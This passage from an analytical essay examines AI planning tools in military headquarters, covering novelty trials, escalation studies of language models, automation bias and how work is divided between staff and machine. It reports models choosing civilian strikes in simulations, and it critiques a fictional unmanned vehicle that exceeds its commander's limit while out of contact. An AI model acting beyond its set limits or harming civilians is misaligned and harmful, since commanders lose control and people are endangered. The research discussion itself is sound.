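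ARC Prize itself warns that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games pause while the player thinks, and the same move in the same state always has the same result. A player can restart a level after making mistakes, and finishing it confirms that the player understood it well enough. In war, the enemy keeps moving while the staff thinks, and a commander who guesses wrong cannot start again. Some of the games include guards, but none has an opponent that searches for the player's weaknesses, as the programs trained against KataGo did.

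The models' training could also have made the games less new to them than to the people. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the two earlier versions of the test lost much of their value. To prevent this, it made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, but it cannot inspect what a company trains on.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are still good evidence that current models can learn how an unfamiliar system works when they are free to experiment with it. Commanders experiment too, with patrols, drones and feints, but people may die in each attempt, so it matters how few attempts a model needs. Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. If the agent in the Navy's simulation learned that efficiently, it might turn back after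 losing one aircraft.

### What was new in DASH 3

DASH 3 looks like a military version of this result, since the best tool's plans were viable twice as often as the operators' plans. The problems were unusual. According to Breaking Defense, they included investigating a mysterious electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel as it drifted. The site says the scenario was as unfamiliar to the software as to the people, and concludes that AI can absorb large amounts of new information without being overwhelmed.

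That conclusion is fair as far as information goes, since people and software received the same briefing. But the briefing contained the commander's intent and tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating each target, so it gave them the kind of rules that an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover. The company with the best score had also cleaned up the data. The trial tested how well software masters a new problem that somebody has described in full. This skill is valuable because much of what is new to a particular officer is already in a manual.

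A trial like SAIL-ON would make part of the briefing false. For example, the organisers could give the enemy's missiles a longer range than the table states, let the tools and crews plan several missions, and record who first reports the error. The DASH 3 organisers announced their surprises, and judging by the published results, nobody has yet run this harder kind of trial.

### Language models in invented crises

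Many decisions in a crisis have no correct answer, so researchers study what language models choose in invented crises and whether those choices are stable. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early and much-cited experiment in which five models played countries in a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. Each day the models picked from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when.

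*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found almost the opposite. Its models could negotiate, match the opponent's move or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. The two experiments used different models, scenarios and lists of options, and these differences may have affected the results as much as any general tendency of language models to escalate.

The second experiment also varied whether the text described outcomes as losses or gains. Prospect theory holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure an equivalent gain. The models mostly did the same, leaning towards matching for losses and negotiating for gains. If twelve fighters are in the air, "this plan saves eight" and "this plan loses four" describe the same outcome, so if a staff gets different advice from the two descriptions, the difference comes from the model and not from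 the plan.

The language of the question can have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) put nine models in a contest between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. The earlier rounds were identical, and only the language of the prompt differed when the model chose its next move. The researchers called the contest an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. A launch wins the game, so the results concern moves in a game more than advice to a government. Officers who all work in English would be unlikely to discover such a difference, though a multinational headquarters might.

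Other changes are harder to judge. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight recent models played out a dispute among allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt emphasised coercion and much less often when it emphasised norms. Escalation here included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as well as military moves. Chinese models also behaved differently from Western ones. A person might reasonably become firmer on learning that an ally was using threats, so some of this sensitivity may be justified. A fuller test would check whether a model's advice stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the language, and changes when something relevant does, such as the direction in which the enemy's trucks are driving.

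Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. All three models chose to strike civilian objects at least some of the time. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The civilian harm that the models accepted also grew as each crisis went on, from an average of 16.5 on the study's casualty scale in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns, an increase that a short trial would not show.

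These models are now old, and the study compared them with each other, not with officers, who would also have lawyers to consult. The gap between the models is still a warning for procurement. When the Pentagon replaces one company's model with another's for reasons unrelated to targeting, as it did in Maven, it may also change how much civilian harm is involved in the drafts planners see.

### Telling when a system is out of its depth

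A staff can ask a model the same question in several wordings and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Developers have more precise methods, called out-of-distribution detection, for flagging inputs unlike the training data. One method uses the sum that a classifier divides by to get a percentage. The classifier described earlier gave 91 per cent both for scores of 4, 1 and 1 and for scores of −2, −5 and −5, but the sums were about 60 and 0.15. A detector can keep this sum and raise an alarm when it falls far below the values that training images usually produce.

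The method catches images that look strange. It will tend to miss a good decoy, which an enemy builds to score highly. It also would not have helped at the river, where each night's traffic looked normal and only the sequence was odd. A program that predicts what will happen next can do better there, because its developers can measure how far events differ from its predictions. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) evaluates such detectors by how many steps they take to raise an alarm once a change becomes visible, and by how often they raise false alarms in the unchanged training environment. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but adds false alarms, so a headquarters has to decide whether late or false alarms do more harm.

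A system is well calibrated if the things it rates at 90 per cent turn out to be true about 90 per cent of the time. Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a number that they choose using test data. Dividing scores of 4, 1 and 1 by two lowers the classifier's confidence that it has found a launcher from 91 to 69 per cent. Scores of −2, −5 and −5 give the same two percentages, so the correction doesn't help the classifier tell a familiar image from a strange one. A number chosen using oblique images may also be quite wrong for images from overhead.

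Abstention means declining to answer and leaving the question to a person. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models in September 2025, alongside its paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On a set of difficult factual questions, o4-mini declined 1 per cent, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. When the newer model answered, it was right 46 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for the older one. A test that counted only correct answers would have ranked the older model higher. The paper argues that such tests teach models to guess. Chadwick and colleagues avoid this problem by giving an aircraft half a mark for turning back.

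Both models have since been superseded, and declining a factual question is easier than recognising that a question leaves out the right answer. A model that responds "I don't know" when asked the height of a bridge may still answer confidently when a staff officer asks whether the division across the river is preparing to attack or to hold its position, because both answers are plausible. The officer could easily add "or neither" to the question. To rely on the answer, the headquarters would have to know how often the model picks "neither" when it is true, and no published trial of a military planning tool seems to have measured that.

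## Dividing the work between staff and machine

An officer who adds "or neither" to a question about the enemy's plans is doing work that the software did not do. Somebody has to decide beforehand that this work belongs to a person, and make sure that person has the time, information and practice to do it. Engineers and psychologists have studied role allocation, the division of tasks and authority between people and machines, since the early 1950s. Most of their experiments took place in simulated cockpits and control rooms, but they still help any headquarters with planning software decide who is responsible for noticing when the plan no longer fits the situation.

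### Lists, levels and stages

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better and what machines do better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing several things at once. A designer could use the list to give each task to whichever did it better.

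The list is dated, since software now recognises patterns well enough to do much of an analyst's searching. A deeper problem is that handing over a task creates a new one. If software searches the drone video, somebody has to know which launchers it tends to miss, and a list of existing tasks doesn't include that job.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the either-or choice with a ten-level scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the cratered air base, level 1 would mean that the staff works without help. At level 2 the software lists every base the fighters could use, at level 3 it narrows the list, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it sends the fighters there if an officer approves, and at level 6 it sends them unless an officer objects in time. From level 7 upwards it sends them without waiting for an officer and reports less at each level,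 until at level 10 it reports nothing and nobody can intervene.

The level of automation can change during a task. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes using measured brain activity to decide when air traffic controllers should get more help. This makes sense for routine overload, but a headquarters that did the same would give the machine the most work when its officers had the least attention left to check it.

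A single scale also does not show which part of the work the machine does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different level. For example, a staff might automate almost all of its searching but still make every choice itself.

| Stage | Nearest part of Boyd's loop | Little automation | Much automation |
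|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Observe | Analysts search all the drone video | Software shows only flagged images |
| Information analysis | Part of orient | Officers plot reports on a map | Software merges the reports and estimates the enemy's plan |
| Decision selection | Decide | The staff writes three courses of action | Software recommends one |
| Action implementation | Act | An officer radios the pilots | Software sends the new route to the aircraft |

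The second row, information analysis, fits least well. It means combining reports into an assessment, which the program at the river did perfectly while leaving the withdrawal off its list. Boyd's orientation also includes taking the assessment apart, and it affects what people look for next. A designer who fills in all four rows could believe the software covers orientation, even though nobody is assigned to question the assessment.

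### Designing for interdependence

In 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and other robotics researchers proposed an alternative called coactive design. The designer asks what people and machines need from each other during each step, rather than which of them should do it. Each must be able to see what the other is doing (observability), predict what it will do next (predictability) and influence what it does (directability).

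Suppose the planning tool at the air base recommends sending all twelve fighters east. In a simple division of labour, the software plans and an officer approves. In an interdependent design, the tool would also show the plan's assumptions, including that the enemy will not attack the eastern base in the next few hours, and which plan it would recommend next if that assumption failed. The officer could mark the assumption as doubtful, and the tool would plan again, perhaps splitting the fighters between two bases.

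This is close to Bryant's method of listing the assumptions that could ruin a plan, except that the software keeps the list. It lets the officer question one specific assumption instead of accepting or rejecting a finished plan. However, the officer still has to decide which assumptions to doubt, and the list can contain only those that the developers gave the software a way to represent. The exchange also takes time, and the fighters have five minutes.

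### What people lose when machines do more

In 2014 researchers in Germany and the United States pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it automated a later stage, or automated the same stage to a higher level. They ranked the designs in each experiment by automation and by results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the measured result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

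| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it stopped. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Workload decreased with more automation, but the decrease was not quite statistically significant and the results varied widely between experiments.

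The trade-off was steepest where designs went from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments with such designs, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A likely reason is that people who choose an action themselves must think about the situation, and so know it better when they have to take over. Apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the pattern holds, the DASH 3 tools, which wrote entire courses of action, are riskier than software that only fuses reports.

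Students took part in all but four of the experiments. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to take over the task by hand. Planning software may not break down at all in a novel situation. The program at the river would have kept giving clear answers, and its users would first have had to notice that something was wrong. The experiments therefore probably understate the difficulty, although some of their measures of awareness counted cases in which people followed wrong advice.

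Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces. They share Charles Perrow's view that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and would rather build design principles from studies of complex work. Their caution applies strongly to a headquarters, where hundreds of people work on many problems at once. But there is no comparable set of experiments on headquarters, so this weak evidence is almost all there is.

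According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, earlier work by David Kaber and Mica Endsley found that people performed best at low to intermediate levels of automation. In one of the best arrangements, person and machine shared the monitoring, planning and selection of options, and the person made the final decision. The 18 pooled experiments don't support this as a general rule, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

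Newer studies also found both benefits and drawbacks to giving machines more of the work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave people in a simulated air traffic control task either more or less help with detecting aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had less help resolved it faster. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 study, people identified targets together with software agents at four levels of autonomy. They correctly identified significantly fewer targets by hand than when the agents acted with their consent or acted unless vetoed. The two results are compatible because the first study measured recovery from a failure and the second measured ordinary performance, and they match the older pattern.

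### Why a team can do worse than its best member

Software in a headquarters usually advises, so it matters whether people advised by software do better than people or software alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If that spread is 15 points, a g of 0.2 is a difference of 3 points.

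People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came mainly in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended, the combination had a small advantage (0.19) that could be due to chance. In a headquarters, drafting courses of action resembles a creation task, and picking one of them resembles a decision task.

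Where people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with its advice 90 per cent. This is probably because people who know a subject can tell when the advice is wrong, while people who don't know it overrule good advice and accept bad.

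In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person received the machine's advice and made the final decision, which is the usual arrangement in military decision support. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and software separate parts of the task beforehand. Those teams did slightly better than the better of the two working alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

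Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations that divided the labour did better in both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the review, and the human team checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so individual figures may contain errors.

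These reviews do not support, as a general rule, an Air Force researcher's prediction that teams will outperform people and machines working alone. If the best DASH 3 tool is right 97 per cent of the time on problems like those in the trial, an officer who overrules it will usually make the plan worse. The case for involving an officer therefore depends on problems unlike those in the trial, and neither review reports separate results for such problems.

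In an invented example, a headquarters faces 100 problems, of which 95 are routine and 5 are novel. The software's plans are viable in 97 per cent of routine cases and 20 per cent of novel ones, and the officer's own plans are viable in 48 per cent of both. The officer overrules the software in three of the novel cases but also, wrongly suspecting trouble, in ten routine ones. The ten routine interventions lose 10 × (0.97 − 0.48), or 4.9 viable plans, and the three novel ones gain 3 × (0.48 − 0.20), or 0.84, so on a simple count the headquarters would do better without the officer.

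The officer is still worth having if a failure in a novel case does more than about six times as much harm as one in a routine case (4.9 / 0.84 = 5.8). Losing a squadron, for example, would do far more than six times the harm of delaying a supply flight. Reducing the false alarms would help more than making the officer a better planner. If the officer wrongly overruled two routine plans instead of ten, the break-even ratio would fall to about 1.2.

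### A synthetic pilot among people

In experiments at the psychologist Nancy Cooke's laboratory at Arizona State University, the machine was a crew member rather than an adviser. Crews of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator knew the route and its restrictions, the photographer knew what each picture required, and the pilot controlled height and speed, so each needed information from the others. In some crews the pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. In others it was an inexperienced person or an experimenter trained to coordinate the crew well.

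Crews with the synthetic pilot scored about as well overall as crews of novices, but crews with the trained experimenter did best. The researchers also created "roadblocks", unexpected problems that crews could overcome only by sharing what each member knew. Crews that passed on information before anyone asked for it tended to cope better. The synthetic pilot flew competently but was poor at volunteering information, so when a surprise came the others had to know what to ask it.

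The lesson applies fairly directly to planning tools, though a three-person drone crew is far smaller than a headquarters. A tool that answers every question correctly can still leave a staff uninformed if the staff doesn't know what to ask. Interdependent design addresses this by requiring the tool to send certain information without a prompt, but its developers still have to know in advance which information will matter.

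### A loop for the machine

Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* adapts Boyd's loop, which describes people, to machines, so that officers can reason about a machine as they reason about an ally or an enemy. Observing, deciding and acting stay much the same, but three of the five items in the orientation box change. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and "machine intelligence" (learned parameters, databases and algorithms) replaces previous experience. The other two items, "new information" and "analysis and synthesis", keep their names.

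Blaha's comparison of machine and human orientation is useful mainly because it reminds a staff that somebody else formed the software's orientation months or years earlier. But an operating system affects software's conclusions far less than culture affects people's, and the training data matter much more than the chip. Blaha also treats analysis and synthesis in a machine mainly as combining results from different programs. This leaves out taking apart a failed concept, which is the part of orientation a staff most needs in a novel situation.

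Blaha adds a sixth item, models of the human user, so that a machine could predict when a pilot is about to lose consciousness or a tired officer is likely to make a mistake. People and machines could then work together in two ways. In one, their loops run side by side and they exchange messages, as when a drone flies for hours out of contact and reports on its return. In the other, each side observes the other's actions, as in satellite control, where operators see events in orbit only through their machines.

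An officer whose loop runs beside the machine's may notice a mismatch because she has other sources. In the tightly coupled arrangement, she sees only what the machine displays, so she inherits any error in its picture. In 1967, General Gavish visited his units and sent his own officers to report separately, which would count as deliberately refusing to depend on a single coupled loop. A headquarters could do the same by keeping one small team that works from the raw reports. Blaha offers these arrangements as ways of thinking and does not test them.

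### From a loop to "predict-act"

Software could also remove the person from the middle of the cycle. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that armed forces are already turning Boyd's loop into a straight line. Software first merges observing and orienting into "recognition", as when an F-35 fighter's computer projects one fused picture onto the pilot's visor. It then begins to anticipate, for instance by forecasting where an enemy will dig in. In the last form, which he calls predict-act, the software acts by itself as soon as its confidence in a forecast passes a set level. The commander only sets the conditions for action beforehand.

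Defences such as the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome already fire at incoming missiles on this principle. It suits them because there is very little time to respond and a missile's path follows the same physical laws in every attack. White also sees the principle spreading to operational planning, as software attaches confidence levels to courses of action. Conditions there are much less favourable. He warns that such software predicts what will happen without necessarily identifying the causes. An enemy can feed it false signals, and two opposing systems could set each other off before anyone intervened.

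His remedies include letting commanders choose how confident the system must be, with near-certainty required in a murky crisis. A higher threshold protects against too little evidence, but in the river example the program had plenty of evidence and the wrong list of explanations. With a threshold of 99.9 per cent, it would have moved reserves against the imaginary attack after ten nights of traffic. A threshold of 99.99 per cent would have delayed the mistake until the fourteenth night.

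White also proposes "circuit-breakers" that stop the system when something looks anomalous, which would work better if designers chose the right test. A rule that halts the program when events become too unlikely under its favoured plan would have stopped it on the sixth night, when the chance of so much traffic under plan A fell below 5 per cent. White also wants the system to respond to uncertainty automatically by acting defensively or doing nothing, which gives a person time to investigate. People can therefore help with novel situations by setting conditions beforehand, but only if one of those conditions checks whether the program's favoured plan is wrong.

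A reader commenting on White's article objects that the scheme bypasses orientation instead of speeding it up. Merging the first two steps into recognition improves what a commander sees, but orientation determines which anomalies the commander finds meaningful. Gary Klein's account of expert decisions, which White cites in support, also includes noticing what is missing and imagining how a plan might fail. The commenter adds that a confidence score reflects choices about data and enemy behaviour that people made long before the fighting. The objection is strongest for planning and weakest for missile defence, where nobody has time to reorient. The commenter proposes a planned pause in which someone asks which single indicator would most change the assessment.

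### Commanding a machine by its purpose

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose extending mission command to machines. Most discussion of autonomous weapons calls for meaningful human control, which they define as a person directly supervising a system and being able to step in. They argue that such supervision defeats the point of autonomy and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. They think a commander should instead state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and let the machine work out the rest.

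They judge that some principles of mission command carry over to machines. A machine can work from a commander's intent and mission orders, within a stated level of risk. It can show initiative within limits and a kind of shared understanding, which amounts to a working model of the task. Mutual trust does not carry over because a machine cannot trust anyone, although a commander can have confidence in it.

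In a fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly covered route, puts concealment before speed, and orders the vehicle to report if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues and reports. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it has entered an area without radio contact. It takes the detour anyway because the commander wanted the soldier saved without delay, and the commander approves afterwards.

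Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and a good human subordinate would probably have done the same. But the limit stopped applying just when the commander could no longer enforce it, so an enemy could widen the machine's freedom by jamming the link. The vehicle also detected the problem because it affected journey time, which the vehicle could measure. If the field hospital had moved, or enemy soldiers had occupied it, the journey time would have been normal and no limit would have applied. The case includes no surprise of this kind, and no experiment accompanies it.

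Boyd explained why human subordinates can handle such surprises. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes him describing mission command as a contract, in which the subordinate serves the superior's purpose and the superior allows wide freedom over the means. He added that the secret of the German system lay in "what's unstated or not communicated". Officers who have trained together don't need to write down that a casualty should not go to a captured hospital. Somebody has to put that into a machine's orders or training, and the most important surprises are the ones nobody thought to include.

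Mission command between people is a better safeguard. The leader of the twelve fighters, for example, is on the scene and might notice reconnaissance drones circling over the eastern base. If his order was "land at the eastern base", he might land anyway. If it was "keep the squadron able to fight tomorrow", he knows the purpose and can divide his aircraft between other bases without asking.

Software could strengthen or undermine that safeguard. Data on every unit may tempt senior commanders to direct each move themselves, and junior leaders under time pressure may follow the machine's advice without much thought. Prussian generals adopted mission command partly because distance and speed had made central direction impossible, and a detailed live display can make it look possible again.

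*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at a US Army laboratory, is more hopeful. In one of its fictional scenes, an enemy jams communications, but the units can coordinate with little contact because the planning software each one carries offers nearly the same options. This would help if the options were good. If the software had misread the situation, however, every unit would be misled in the same way, and their agreement would seem to confirm the mistake.

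McDowell and colleagues themselves warn that designers tend to replace the human habits, such as repeating orders and rethinking ideas in groups, that keep a force working towards one goal. Another of these habits is the back brief, in which subordinates tell the commander in detail how they intend to carry out the order, so that misunderstandings come out before the operation (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). They cite the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, where units relied on radio without meeting face to face and, in the confusion, an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit. Hepworth's vehicle also gives a back brief, which can reveal whether it has recorded the limits correctly, but a human subordinate might also ask whether the commander has thought about the hospital.

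### Smaller staffs and the loss of skill

If software does more of the staff's work, a headquarters may not need as many officers. The essay in War on the Rocks argues for cutting the people who produce information and keeping those with the experience to challenge it. The cuts would start with collecting data and assembling briefings, which take many hours and little judgment. A smaller headquarters needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it can move, hide and spread out more easily. This is a serious advantage when enemy drones and long-range missiles can destroy a headquarters.

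The remaining officers may miss something a larger group would have caught. Suppose each of ten officers has a 10 per cent chance of spotting the air-base trap, independently of the others. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With three such officers it falls to 27 per cent. If the three are experienced enough to have a 25 per cent chance each, it rises to 58 per cent. Expertise can therefore make up for most of the lost numbers, but if all three officers depend on the same display, their chances are no longer independent and the real figure will be lower.

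A larger staff can also better withstand losses. A headquarters with three experienced planners loses a third of its judgment if one is killed or cut off. War on the Rocks concedes this and warns that a staff that always plans with machines may be unable to plan when the network fails or the data go bad. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". Operators have to take over when things go wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that builds that skill.

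Cutting junior posts also causes the same loss, but more slowly. Officers learn to challenge estimates by writing many themselves and having a superior find the mistakes. If software writes the estimates, today's experienced officers can still judge them, but it is not clear where their successors will learn to. Another fictional scene by McDowell and colleagues suggests one answer. A staff sergeant begins by comparing battlefield images with the machine's interpretations, then studies plans from the viewpoints of intelligence, fires and supply, and only later adjusts the plans that software drafts. Her early jobs teach her where the machine goes wrong, but they take years, and an armed force that adopted the software to save posts would be tempted to cut them.

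Practice without the machine is the more immediate remedy. White recommends choosing plans at random and making the staff reconstruct the reasoning behind them by hand. Army staffs already practice estimating, recommending and writing orders in simulated exercises, and the larger exercises include a live opponent who makes his own decisions, as Madison and colleagues describe. Running some of these exercises with the planning software switched off would show how much skill the staff still has, though it would take up time that the software was supposed to save.

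War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon pick one headquarters to test a smaller staff with AI support. Such a trial could easily become another comparison of speed, which the smaller staff would probably win. The trial would be more informative if the organisers cut the network halfway through, let the opponent depart from the plan, and recorded how long each staff took to notice the departure.

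## When people trust the machine, and when they should

An opponent who departs from the plan would surprise a staff that trusted its software too much. A staff that doubted all of the software's output might notice sooner, but would use up most of the time the software was supposed to save. How much an officer should rely on a machine depends on how often it is right in the kind of case she faces. A headquarters can measure that for familiar cases but can mostly only guess for new ones.

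### Calibrated trust and two ways to miss it

In 2004 the engineers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of depending on that agent. Trust and reliance can differ, since an officer with five minutes to redirect twelve fighters may follow a tool she distrusts. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

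Lee and See also wanted trust to rise and fall with the machine's performance, and to apply to particular functions at particular times. An officer who believes a planning tool's fuel figures but doubts its guesses about the enemy is better prepared for a novel situation than one who considers the whole tool "about 90 per cent reliable".

People with automation bias rely on a machine without checking it enough. They make an error of commission when they act on its wrong advice, for example by sending the fighters to the eastern base because the software recommended it. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by never looking at the one missile launcher in ten that the detector missed.

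People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine that is more reliable than their own judgement. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Rejecting a machine's correct assessment can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

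### What it costs to overrule too often

Telling officers to check more reduces automation bias but increases wrongful rejection. In the earlier example of 100 problems, the officer lost more viable plans by wrongly overruling the software in ten routine cases than she gained by overruling it in three novel ones. The same trade-off also determines how strong an officer's doubt should be before she acts on it. Suppose a more capable officer works in a headquarters where 95 per cent of cases are familiar and 5 per cent are new. On familiar cases the machine is right 98 per cent of the time and the officer 85 per cent. On new cases the machine is right 40 per cent of the time and the officer 60 per cent.

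Suppose 95 per cent of cases are familiar and the rest are new. The machine is right in 98 per cent of familiar cases but only 40 per cent of new ones, where an officer using her own judgement is right in 60 per cent. If she always accepts the machine's answer, she is right in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 95.1 per cent of cases. If she could tell new cases from familiar ones perfectly, and used her own judgement only on the new ones, she would be right in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 96.1 per cent, a gain of one percentage point.

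Now suppose that she catches every new case but also wrongly overrules the machine in 10 per cent of the familiar ones. Her accuracy on familiar cases falls to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 96.7 per cent, and her overall accuracy to 94.9 per cent. She would do better if she never checked. Even when she catches every new case, checking improves her overall accuracy only if she wrongly overrules the machine in fewer than about 8 per cent of familiar ones.

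These percentages weight every error equally. The table shows the number of errors in 1,000 cases, then the total harm if an error on a new case is ten times as harmful as one on a familiar case.

| What the officer does | Errors in 950 familiar cases | Errors in 50 new cases | Right overall | Cost if new errors count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the machine | 19 | 30 | 95.1% | 319 |
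| Always uses her own judgement | 143 | 20 | 83.8% | 343 |
| Switches perfectly | 19 | 20 | 96.1% | 219 |
| Catches every new case, overrules 10% of familiar ones | 31 | 20 | 94.9% | 231 |

The over-suspicious officer now does much better than the one who always accepts the machine's advice. She starts to do better once an error on a new case is about 1.2 times as harmful as one on a familiar case. If it were more than about 12 times as harmful, even an officer who could not tell new cases from familiar ones should always ignore the machine.

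The same figures can be used to work out how sure an officer should be that a case is new before she overrules the machine. Overruling gains 20 percentage points of accuracy if the case is new and loses 13 if it is familiar. If errors on new and familiar cases are equally serious, overruling is worthwhile only when the chance that the case is new exceeds 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.20), or 39 per cent. If errors on new cases are ten times as serious, the threshold drops to about 6 per cent. Since 5 per cent of all cases are new, almost any sign that a case is unusual would then justify overruling the machine. So an officer sorting supply requests can reasonably wait for strong evidence that a case is new before she overrules the machine, but one who approves strikes should overrule it on even a slight suspicion.

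### A good record on familiar cases

The officer in this example knows that the machine is right 40 per cent of the time on new cases. A real officer would not know this and would have to judge the machine by its record. If she had seen it only in exercises built from familiar problems, she would expect it to be right 98 per cent of the time. After a long spell of mixed cases, she would expect 95 per cent. Both estimates would fit what she had seen, but they would be far too high for the next new case.

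She may also have seen no new cases. If 5 per cent of cases are new, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that a run of 20 contains none. Heavy use, such as US Central Command's reported use of Maven during the war with Iran, quickly builds a long record, but most of it covers the common kinds of case.

One respondent in Lushenko's (2026) *AI, trust, and the war room*, a survey of senior American officers, wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy before trusting a strike system that has no human to hold accountable. The machine in the example would meet that threshold, with 95.1 per cent accuracy overall, while getting 60 per cent of new cases wrong.

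A machine's good record also makes people check it less. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The better a machine is at familiar cases, the less prepared its users may be for a new one. A headquarters could keep separate scores for familiar and new cases, but it would first have to recognise which cases were new.

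### Aircraft silhouettes in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people behave with a fallible adviser. They ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their features. They practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, in which the aircraft was partly hidden.

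After most answers, respondents saw a recommendation and could change their answer or keep it. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained "under these conditions" or still in testing. The survey randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

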